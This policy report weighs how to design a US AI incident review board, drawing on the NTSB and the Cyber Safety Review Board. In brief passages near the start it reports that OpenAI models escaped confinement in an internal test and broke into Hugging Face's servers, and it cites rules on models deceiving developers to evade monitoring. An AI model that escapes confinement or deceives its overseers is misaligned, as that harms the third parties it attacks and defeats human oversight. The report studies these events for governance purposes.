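# Designing an AI Security Review Board: mandate, members, choice of incidents and limits on disclosure

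## What an AI Security Review Board would do

An AI Security Review Board is a proposed public body that would investigate serious incidents involving artificial intelligence, find their causes and publish the lessons. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. After a plane crash, its investigators recover the flight recorders, establish the cause and recommend changes. They do not fine the airline and cannot make anyone follow the recommendations.

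As of early December 2026, the United States has no AI Security Review Board. The closest thing to one is a bill. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 18 November that members of both parties wanted a single body for cyber and AI incidents. Interest in the idea had revived in July, when OpenAI models escaped confinement during an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called that breach a turning point.

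An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used in laws and databases and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The public AI Incident Database accepts them. The European Union's AI Act covers only harm that has happened, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), covers some near misses. Its clause on loss of control applies only where someone dies or is injured, but another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A review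 board's definition determines which cases it may open, so a board using the European one could not investigate a model that escaped its test environment but caused no harm.

### Reporting, investigating, regulating and blaming

An AI Security Review Board would investigate the causes of AI incidents. People debating such incidents often confuse this work with reporting them, regulating the industry or assigning blame.

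Reporting means telling an outside body that something happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats it as a way of collecting information, and much of the design consists of deciding who must report and for what purpose. Mandatory systems seem to collect far more reports than voluntary ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites a comparison of two systems for recording medical errors in New York State. The state's mandatory system logged 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap is probably because the voluntary scheme asked only for events that ended in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The United States has neither kind of system for AI at national level. In mid-2026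 the law firm Wiley noted, in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents.

Incident reports provide counts and patterns but seldom causes. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national incident database. The group argued that companies could look for the root cause once they saw several similar cases. Under that plan, companies would still do the investigating.

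An investigation starts from one event and works backwards. Investigators secure the records, interview the people involved, reconstruct the sequence of events and test rival explanations against it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the technical records for an AI system include how users interacted with it, what actions its agents took and any changes to its task or permissions. Organisational records also matter, including which safeguards the company had documented, how it changed the design after release and who approved the changes. A board would use this evidence to try to identify the root cause, meaning the underlying condition that let the incident happen, and recommend ways to remove it.

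Regulators write binding rules and punish violations. In American road safety, separate agencies investigate and regulate. The NTSB investigates but, as Dixon and Frase explain, can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can set and enforce standards, and in 2021 it ordered makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report crashes. Much of the current pressure on Congress is for an AI regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Both plans aim to check companies before anything goes wrong, whereas a review board would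 investigate after an incident.

One agency could hold both roles. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a single government agency the authority to obtain evidence, including by extensively testing the model from outside and having some access to its internal workings, and to make all relevant AI providers improve their security. The agency could then act on its findings faster, but engineers would probably tell an interviewer less if they knew the interviewer could order changes to the product.

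Courts and prosecutors deal with blame and liability, while an investigator works out what would have prevented the incident. These roles are hard to keep separate in practice, because a finding that managers switched off a safeguard reads as an accusation, however neutral its wording. Australian law says that the country's cyber review board may neither apportion blame nor provide the means to determine liability. A commentary in Lawfare objects that this rule weakens the board's ability to point out when a breach resulted from the victim organisation's own poor decisions.

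### Who examines AI incidents now

Without a board, investigating an incident falls to whoever has access or authority, usually the company first. It holds the logs, the model and the staff who ran it, so it can reconstruct events better than anyone else, but it cannot credibly judge whether its own decisions were at fault. OpenAI and Hugging Face began by investigating the July breach together, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). A company's view of its own systems is also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

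Outside experts the company invites can check its account against the records it shares, but they can learn little about those it withholds. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, wrote their own report on the July breach. A Lawfare podcast discussed it alongside OpenAI's report. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complain that voluntary transparency of this general kind goes only as far as the companies allow.

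A regulator can establish whether a company broke a rule that the regulator enforces, but it may lack the authority to investigate why a failure happened if no rule was broken. NHTSA could investigate crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot because it regulates car safety. No federal agency has an equivalent remit for general-purpose AI.

Congress can summon witnesses and put their answers on the public record, but a hearing seldom yields a technical reconstruction of what a system did. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* called on lawmakers to examine the period after Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI noticed the activity in its own systems. Reconstructing that period requires access logs and people who can read them. Members of Congress have acknowledged that they have much to learn. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers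 launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported in November that 26 House members had formed a group to hear briefings from developers and independent experts, and that its founders said Congress needed "to better understand these risks".

### The CSET proposal and a board that only advised

The comparison with the NTSB predates the July breach. In June 2023, OODA Loop's *Is It Time for an AI NTSB* expressed surprise that review boards had not gained more ground in the debate over AI rules that followed GPT-4's release. CSET made the idea more specific in March 2024, when Dixon and Frase recommended an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. Under their larger scheme, companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and the public could report additional ones, and a standard classification would make the reports comparable. The agency would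 look for the root cause of each significant incident and issue safety recommendations.

They also wanted developers to build systems that an investigator could examine after an incident, using the flight recorder as an analogy. An AI equivalent might capture the system's surroundings, or a "snapshot" of the model's technical data, at the time of the incident. They conceded that companies would worry about proprietary data and security, and advised addressing this early to avoid resistance.

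The evidence behind the proposal is stronger for compulsory reporting than for an investigating agency. Dixon and Frase support compulsory reporting with the New York hospital figures and with crash data from NHTSA, which investigated 42 crashes with likely driver-assistance involvement between 2016 and 2021 but recorded 522 in roughly the first two years of its reporting order. Comparing investigations with reports overstates the effect of the order. Dixon and Frase support an investigating agency with the general record of transport safety, but they don't measure what investigations added to it. They also left most of the design for later, including who would sit on the board, how it would get documents from an unwilling company, and how to define a "significant" incident, which they put off until someone had built the classification system. They expected the agency both to keep companies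 accountable and to learn from failures, and these aims can conflict.

A month after the CSET paper, the Department of Homeland Security announced a body with a confusingly similar name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). The board had 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. It planned to meet quarterly. It was to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, on using AI safely, but its task did not include investigating incidents.

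The board lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, as Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025) records. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board and seven other bodies, effective 7 March. The only reason it gives is that termination was in the department's best interest. Because the board was discretionary, the Secretary could end it without asking Congress, which would not be true of a successor that Congress established by statute.

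A July 2026 bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up a similarly named Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but that board would deal with testing frontier models before their public release.

### Four design questions

Anyone drafting a law for a review board has to decide what the board may do, who sits on it, which incidents it reviews and what it may publish.

The board's mandate sets out its legal purpose, the events it covers and its powers. It can cover only security breaches or any serious harm from AI, and it can include or exclude near misses. The main choice about powers is whether the board can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to produce documents or testify, or must rely on the goodwill of the company under review. Subpoena power lets the board pursue an inquiry that the company would rather avoid, though company lawyers may then limit investigators'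 access to engineers. Duties to keep records also belong in the mandate, because a subpoena can't produce logs that were never kept.

Choosing members is difficult because a few companies hold so much of the knowledge about frontier models. Full-time members, who hold no other job while serving, have fewer conflicts of interest, but their technical knowledge goes out of date. Part-time members from industry have current knowledge, but their employers have a stake in the result. A hybrid board combines a full-time core with part-time members from government or industry. Members with a conflict ordinarily recuse themselves, which means withdrawing from the case, but the membership of the Homeland Security board suggests that recusals could quickly leave a panel short of members. If that board had investigated an incident at OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive would have had to step aside, and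 the heads of Anthropic and Alphabet would have been judging a competitor.

No board could investigate every incident. The AI Incident Database already held 547 separate incidents by September 2023, according to Dixon and Frase. The law can require the board to investigate every event above a threshold of harm, let a minister or official refer cases to it, or let the board choose cases under published selection criteria. A fixed threshold protects the board from pressure to avoid an embarrassing case, but it also makes the board take some routine ones. Sidhu and colleagues raise a further problem: when one model does a little harm in each of many separate deployments, it is unclear whether that is one incident or many. If each deployment counts as its own incident, all of them could fall below the threshold and the board could miss the whole episode.

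The last decision is how much to disclose. Evidence about an AI incident may include trade secrets, classified intelligence or enough technical detail for someone to repeat the attack. The board could publish everything, publish a report with sensitive passages removed, or give the government a full version and the public a summary. The law can also keep evidence given to an investigator, known as protected material, from courts, regulators or the public.

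The board's need for candid evidence from companies conflicts with its need to tell the public enough to be believed and useful. There is a good case for secrecy, because an engineer will explain more freely why a safeguard failed if no plaintiff's lawyer can ever use the transcript. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to take the findings on trust, and other developers cannot guard against a weakness that the board redacts from its published report. Subpoenas help only in part, because they can produce the documents, but investigators will still need someone inside the company to explain what an unfamiliar log records and which warnings the staff had chosen to ignore.

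## The National Transportation Safety Board: full-time members with subpoena power

The National Transportation Safety Board can compel a company to hand over evidence about an accident. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). By September 2025 it had investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States and issued 15,682 safety recommendations across all forms of transport. It was the model for the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which reviewed major cyber incidents until January 2025.

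The staff is small for this workload. The board had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal 2024, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze. Its budget was $145 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the President requested the same amount, plus $42 million to move the headquarters.

### Five members and their powers

The board's legal basis is chapter 11 of title 49 of the US Code, which FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11* reproduces. The President appoints five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party. At least three must have technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of a field such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or transport regulation. Members whose terms have ended may stay until a successor arrives. Three members make a quorum.

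Members serve full time, and a career staff of engineers and other specialists runs the investigations. The statute also allows a special board of inquiry when an air accident raises a substantial question of public safety. One NTSB member chairs this special board, and the President appoints two members of the public to it. The public members must have relevant training and no financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident. The special board has the same authority as the NTSB.

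An NTSB investigator who shows credentials and written notice may enter the property where the accident happened or the wreckage lies and do anything the investigation requires. Investigators may also inspect any related record, process or facility during reasonable hours. The chair or a delegate can sign subpoenas for testimony and documents. If a recipient ignores a subpoena, the board can sue in a federal district court, and a judge can punish anyone who defies the resulting order.

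One clause lets the board demand any recorded information relevant to an accident from the operator or manufacturer, and from their suppliers, subsidiaries and parent companies. The board may also demand whatever it needs to interpret the recording, and enough design data to run its own physical simulations, so investigators don't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of what a flight recorder shows.

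Anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. But the civil penalty for breaking the rules on preserving an aircraft is at most $1,000 a day, which would be negligible for a large AI company.

### Which accidents the board investigates

Congress gave the board the least choice in aviation, where it must investigate every civil aircraft accident or have someone else do so. On the railways, it must investigate accidents that kill someone or cause substantial property damage, and most accidents involving passenger trains. The main exceptions are collisions at road crossings and accidents involving trespassers. The board must also investigate major marine casualties and pipeline accidents that cause a death, substantial property damage or significant environmental harm.

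The board chooses which road accidents to investigate. It can also investigate any other transport accident that it considers catastrophic, that involves a recurring problem, or whose investigation would serve the purposes of the statute. Investigating near misses is mostly discretionary too. The board writes the rules for reporting aviation incidents, which include events short of an accident, and may investigate them.

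Two provisions expose these choices to scrutiny. Each year the board must give Congress a list of the accidents it was required to investigate but did not, and explain why. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must also examine how the board selects accidents. Both checks would be easy for an AI security review board to copy.

The NTSB's broad duty to investigate brings it more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year. It also assists with about 450 foreign ones. The domestic cases alone amount to roughly three a year for every employee, including those who do no investigating, so only a few cases can receive a long inquiry. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to Congress and then report its progress every 90 days.

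Most NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies. But if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the board must give priority to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It can continue its own inquiry.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342 near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Because one of the aircraft was civil, the NTSB led the investigation, and the military took part.

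Investigators recovered the recorders from both aircraft and gathered evidence on the helicopter's instruments, the control tower and the Army crew's route. The board questioned witnesses at a public hearing in the summer of 2025. It put the evidence in a docket, the investigation's public file, which ran to more than 19,000 pages (NTSB, 2026).

The investigators also tested whether a known safety device would have helped. Aircraft in most controlled airspace must broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B Out. A companion system, ADS-B In, receives the broadcasts and can warn a crew about nearby traffic, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, did not require it. In a simulation of the accident, an ADS-B In system alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

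In January 2026 the members presented the probable cause at a public meeting. *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, lists three main elements: a helicopter route ran too close to a runway, controllers in an overloaded tower lost track of the situation, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of instrument errors. The first and third were organisational failures that predated the flight. The board issued 74 findings (its conclusions about what happened and why) and 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and the Departments of Defense and Transportation.

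One recommendation was to require ADS-B In on all aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out. The board had urged similar measures several times over two decades, including after a 2019 collision in Alaska, and the FAA had not adopted them. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the accident would not have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In. Her claim goes a little further than the simulation, which showed when the crew would have heard a warning but not what they would have done next.

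The Secretary of Transportation must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary may accept all of it, accept part of it or refuse it, but must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the exchange.

Only Congress could make the ADS-B In recommendation mandatory without the FAA's agreement. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to do so, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. The chair of the House transport committee objected to the burden on private pilots. Homendy replied that portable receivers cost as little as $400, although fitting the system to American Airlines' Airbus A321s cost about $50,000 per aircraft.

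House committees put forward a different bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 four NTSB members wrote to the committee leaders that they could not support it, because it would carry out only some of the board's recommendations and left out the ADS-B In requirement. The committees then met with the board and revised the bill. By 25 March the board accepted, in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), that the new version would address its recommendations once agencies had completed the required actions. The House and Senate still had to reconcile their bills.

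The board could not vote on the bill or veto it, but anyone could compare the bill with the board's detailed public record, and the board published its own side-by-side comparison. That was enough to change the text within a month, but only after 67 people had died. The FAA had not acted on the earlier ADS-B In recommendations, which followed smaller accidents.

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, engine and signalling system, so it borrows experts from the companies involved, under an arrangement called the party system. The board's regulations, rather than the statute, set out most of the system's details.

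After a major accident, the NTSB's investigator-in-charge names the parties to the investigation. The FAA takes part by right. The other parties are organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and that can supply useful technical knowledge. They might include an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. Each party names a coordinator, who signs an agreement to follow the NTSB's direction.

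The investigator-in-charge then sorts the parties' specialists into groups on subjects such as engines, aircraft structure or air traffic control. An NTSB employee leads each group, and its members examine the evidence together and check the factual record for errors. That record goes into the docket. The parties may submit their own view of the cause, but they take no part in the board's analysis or vote. The statute likewise lets other government agencies participate in an investigation but not in the decision on probable cause. It also gives the board sole authority to decide how to conduct a test and who may watch.

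The system is more reliable than it may sound because the parties are rivals. An airline and a manufacturer each have strong reason to challenge the other's account, for example when the manufacturer blames the pilots. This check fails when only one party knows about a piece of evidence.

That happened after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. The NTSB concluded in 2000 that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit outside the tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied the heating of fuel in the same tank in 1980 for the Air Force, which flew a military version of the 747. The study was directly relevant to how the vapour could have become explosive, but investigators did not receive it until 1999.

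Whether Boeing hid the study or failed to connect it with the accident, the investigators went without it for years, even though they had subpoena power throughout. A demand for all research on the tank's temperature might have produced the study, but only if Boeing had searched its military files as well as its civil ones.

The NTSB asked RAND, a research institute, to review its methods. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999) found that the board depended on the parties' expertise, but that a company facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest that could compromise an investigation. It proposed keeping the party system and adding independent specialists from universities, government laboratories and agencies such as NASA. It also called for better training and management of the board's overworked staff. Independent specialists can challenge a company's interpretation of the evidence and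 may know which studies it should have done, but they cannot produce a document that only the company knows it has.

### What the board may publish

By statute, anyone may request a copy of a record the board has received, unless a specific exception applies, and the board must publish its accident reports online for free.

Trade secrets are one exception. The board may pass them to another federal agency that asks for them for official use, to a congressional committee with jurisdiction, or to a court that will keep them confidential. It may also disclose them to the public without the company's consent to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the company and let it comment, unless the delay would be dangerous.

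The rules for cockpit recordings are stricter. The board may never publish the audio. It releases the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports enter the docket. In a lawsuit, a judge who has privately reviewed the material may give a party more of it, but only if that party could not otherwise have a fair trial. The judge must then restrict its use to the case. These limits give pilots some assurance that recordings of their conversations will not be broadcast.

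The board must also withhold safety information that companies volunteer outside any accident investigation if it finds that publication would discourage them from volunteering more.

The statute also bars litigants from using any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Without this rule, each sentence on probable cause could be worth millions of dollars to one side, and the parties would fight over the wording. Under the board's regulations, the bar applies only to the report that the members adopt, so litigants may still use investigators' factual reports. The bar also does not expressly cover criminal trials or regulators' enforcement actions. Engineers who speak to the NTSB therefore have no general promise that the information will stay with the board.

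### How secure the members are

The statute allows the President to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". For decades that wording appeared to give members secure terms, but it no longer does.

On 5 May 2025 the White House dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, in a short email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Brown sued. In February 2026 the Senate confirmed his replacement, John DeLeeuw, by 50 votes to 45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). DeLeeuw was a pilot and an executive at American Airlines. Full-time service ends a member's job in the industry but does not erase past ties, so a board of this kind still needs recusal rules.

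In March 2026 the President removed a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff, misuse of government resources and missed meetings. Inman denied the allegations (Funk 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). If true, they might well have met the statutory test, but Inman said he was given no explanation when he was dismissed.

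The law changed on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency whose members had similar protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported such protection. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Court did not fully define executive power, but said it includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal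 Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history.

The *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), written by Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown, argued that NTSB members do not exercise substantial executive power. That was plausible, because they mainly investigate and recommend. But the board also issues regulations, hears appeals over pilots' certificates and can go to court to enforce its orders. On 31 October 2026 a federal district judge ruled that NTSB members do exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect them from removal, and dismissed the case. A higher court could still disagree, but the Supreme Court has shown little willingness to make exceptions. Less than two weeks before the district judge's ruling, it had let the dismissal of a labour board member stand without comment (Naham, 2026, *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming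 judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves*).

Under the current rulings, Congress probably cannot give an AI review board compulsory powers and also protect its members from being fired. Congress could leave out the appeals work, which an AI board would not need. It could hardly leave out court enforcement, because a company could then ignore a subpoena without penalty, but a board that takes companies to court looks more like an executive agency.

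Some protections do not depend on members' job security. The NTSB must send its budget requests and legislative comments to Congress at the same time as to the White House, and no other agency may require the board to get approval first. Members may discuss business in private only if they take no vote, later publish a summary and, where the board has members from both parties, include at least one from each. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could require a supermajority for decisions, so that a board balanced between the parties could not act without the vote of at least one minority member.

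A quorum rule gives the Senate some influence, since it can withhold consent from nominees until the board has too few members to act. It also lets the President halt the board by dismissing members and nominating no one. In August 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Michael Graham's departure would leave the NTSB with three members, the minimum for a quorum, unless another took a seat before 2 October.

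### What would carry over to AI

An AI board could use much of the statute with little change, including the subpoenas, the right to inspect electronic records and the mix of cases the board must investigate and cases it chooses. The clause on recorders would be especially useful because, applied to AI, it would let investigators demand logs from the developer, the cloud provider and the customer, along with the information needed to read them. The right to obtain design data for independent simulations suggests a similar right for an AI board to run the model under its own control.

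Aviation investigators also have wreckage, which is hard to hide and which the law forbids anyone to move except under the board's rules. The evidence of an AI incident sits on the company's servers, where routine deletion could destroy it before anyone outside the company knows about the incident. The duty to keep records would therefore have to begin as soon as the company discovers the incident. Investigators can copy a model and run it again, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft. But they would need the original instructions, tools and settings, and even then the model might behave differently.

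Flight recorders work because regulators require them and specify what they must capture. No comparable standard covers AI systems, so each company decides what to log and how long to keep the logs. The AI flight recorder that Dixon and Frase recommended would have to be in place before an incident, and Congress or a regulator would have to require it, because a board that only investigates cannot.

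The FBI rule would also matter far more for an AI board. Few plane crashes are crimes, but many AI incidents involve fraud or hacking, and in some, investigators will first have to determine whether a person directed the model to break in or it did so without being told to. If the board had to yield to the FBI whenever a crime looked possible, it could lose priority in many of its most important cases.

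The NTSB can also address many of its recommendations to the FAA, which has the authority to carry them out. General-purpose AI has no equivalent federal regulator, so an AI board would address most of its recommendations to the companies themselves. Congress could require frontier developers to respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, as the Secretary of Transportation must. A developer could still refuse, as the FAA in effect did for two decades over ADS-B In, and no agency could overrule it.

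## The Cyber Safety Review Board: part-time members without subpoenas

The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked most of the NTSB's powers. Its members kept their other jobs, companies could decline to answer its questions, and senior officials chose its cases. It completed three reviews between February 2022 and March 2024.

### An executive order instead of a statute

President Biden ordered the board's creation on 12 May 2021, in section 5 of Executive Order 14028 (Federal Register, 2021). The Secretary of Homeland Security had to convene the board after any cyber incident serious enough for federal agencies to form a joint response group. The President or the Secretary could also convene it at any time. An executive order was quicker than a statute, but as ProPublica pointed out, a president cannot allocate money from Congress or grant subpoena power.

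The order reserved seats for the Departments of Defense and Justice, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks. Other seats would go to cybersecurity or software companies. The order set no limit on the board's size, but the Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) capped it at 20 standing members. It had about 15, eight from government and seven from the private sector. The chair had to be a federal official and the deputy a private-sector member. For the first two reviews, Robert Silvers, an under secretary at Homeland Security, was chair and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy.

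CISA's director appointed the members. Private-sector members served two-year terms without pay, signed non-disclosure agreements and were meant to offer their own judgement rather than their employer's. Every member had to be eligible for a security clearance, although Silvers later said the vast majority of the information in the three reviews was unclassified.

The 2023 charter gave the board the equivalent of seven full-time staff and $3.2 million, about 2% of the NTSB's budget. The board had less staff support at the start. In an October 2022 assessment of its first review, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) complained that its members, all senior executives, had filled staffing gaps in their own time. It asked CISA to promptly assign the five employees promised by the charter then in force.

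A majority of members had to approve each report, and dissenters could attach a minority report. The Secretary then had to send the report to the President unaltered. The President's confidentiality privilege covered the report, so the public could see a version only if the government waived the privilege. The charter also barred the board from publishing non-public information without written consent from whoever controlled it, so a company that cooperated could still stop the board from publishing what it had handed over.

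### Log4j: a flaw in free software

In its first review, the board examined how a flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software, had caused a worldwide emergency, and how well organisations had coped. Log4j records what a program is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j. Someone else made the flaw public before Apache released a fix. Attackers could easily use it to take broad control of a machine, and nobody had a full list of the systems that contained Log4j.

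The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) drew on interviews with nearly 80 organisations and individuals and their answers to written questions. China's government sent a statement but did not answer when asked whether it had punished Alibaba for reporting the vulnerability to Apache. Some organisations refused some or all of the board's requests. Members still called this an "easy" review for cooperation, because few of those involved were under investigation for their role.

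In July 2022 the board reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw in Log4j, and that hackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. It was cautious about this conclusion because many organisations did not record such attacks and nobody kept an authoritative count. The response still took a lot of work, and one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

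Its 19 recommendations included keeping accurate inventories of software, training developers in security and paying for the upkeep of open-source code, much of which volunteers maintain. The board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) listed two policies under the report's impact, a White House recommendation to make software manufacturers responsible for insecure products and a CISA plan for using open-source software safely in government. Both fit the board's advice, but there is little evidence that the board caused them. The order that created the board already contained many measures on software security, so the administration was moving toward such policies before the review began.

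### Lapsus$: teenagers and text messages

CISA's director announced in December 2022 that the board's second review would examine Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers. The group had broken into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stolen source code and demanded money. In April 2022 it had eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil. The board set out to learn how such a small group kept getting past expensive defences. Experts could not reliably tell its attacks from those of similar groups, so the board studied the methods the groups had in common.

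The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) drew on about 130 public sources and on information from nearly 40 organisations and individuals. The board approached companies that had already disclosed an attack, and several cooperated but others declined. The board thought it had enough evidence for strong recommendations, which seems fair for those about common attack techniques. But the companies that cooperated may not have been typical, since those with the most embarrassing failures had the most reason to decline. The board named victims only if they agreed or a public source had already identified them.

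One major weakness was the use of text messages to confirm logins. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, so that login codes go to the attacker. The hackers also bought stolen passwords, broke in through outsourcing firms and sent phone and internet companies fake emergency requests for customer data. Organisations that confirmed logins with an app or a physical token were especially resilient.

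The board made ten recommendations. It urged companies to stop using text messages for logins and move towards systems without passwords, and it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission to act against SIM swapping. It also suggested that Congress consider funding programmes that steer young hackers away from crime.

In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules to protect phone customers from SIM swaps, and its chairwoman cited the board's recommendation. This is the clearest case of the board's advice becoming binding, and it depended on the FCC's existing authority over phone companies. The advice to private companies had no such backing. In September 2023, a month after the report came out, hackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM.

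### The 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion

The third review concerned a failure at a single company, Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations and in the accounts of more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

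The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Other parts of the service accept the token if the signature is valid, so anyone holding the key can forge tokens for any account it covers. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had intended to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw in Microsoft's system allowed the key to work on the email of companies and government agencies too.

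The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June, the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and an alert they had written flagged more activity the next day. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.

On 11 August the Secretary of Homeland Security assigned the board to assess the intrusion and to examine how cloud companies in general verify users' identities. The board interviewed 20 organisations for its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft gave briefings and written answers. The board also questioned victims, US and British security agencies, and rival cloud companies including Google, Amazon and Oracle.

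The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had been replacing its consumer signing keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage and had no automatic system to replace them. Nothing alerted staff when a key was too old. These lapses were harder to excuse because rivals had stronger safeguards. Google, for example, kept a database of many of the credentials it issued, so it could reject one it had never created. The board judged that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

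Nobody established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft's staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months after the discovery, they still could not say when or how the theft happened, because the company lacked the necessary logs.

The board made 25 recommendations. The first was that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines. The second was that the company's leaders consider giving security work priority over new cloud features. Other recommendations applied to the whole industry. For example, cloud providers should give customers access logs at no extra charge and keep the logs for at least six months. The board also wanted CISA to check the major cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results, naming any company that refused to provide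 information.

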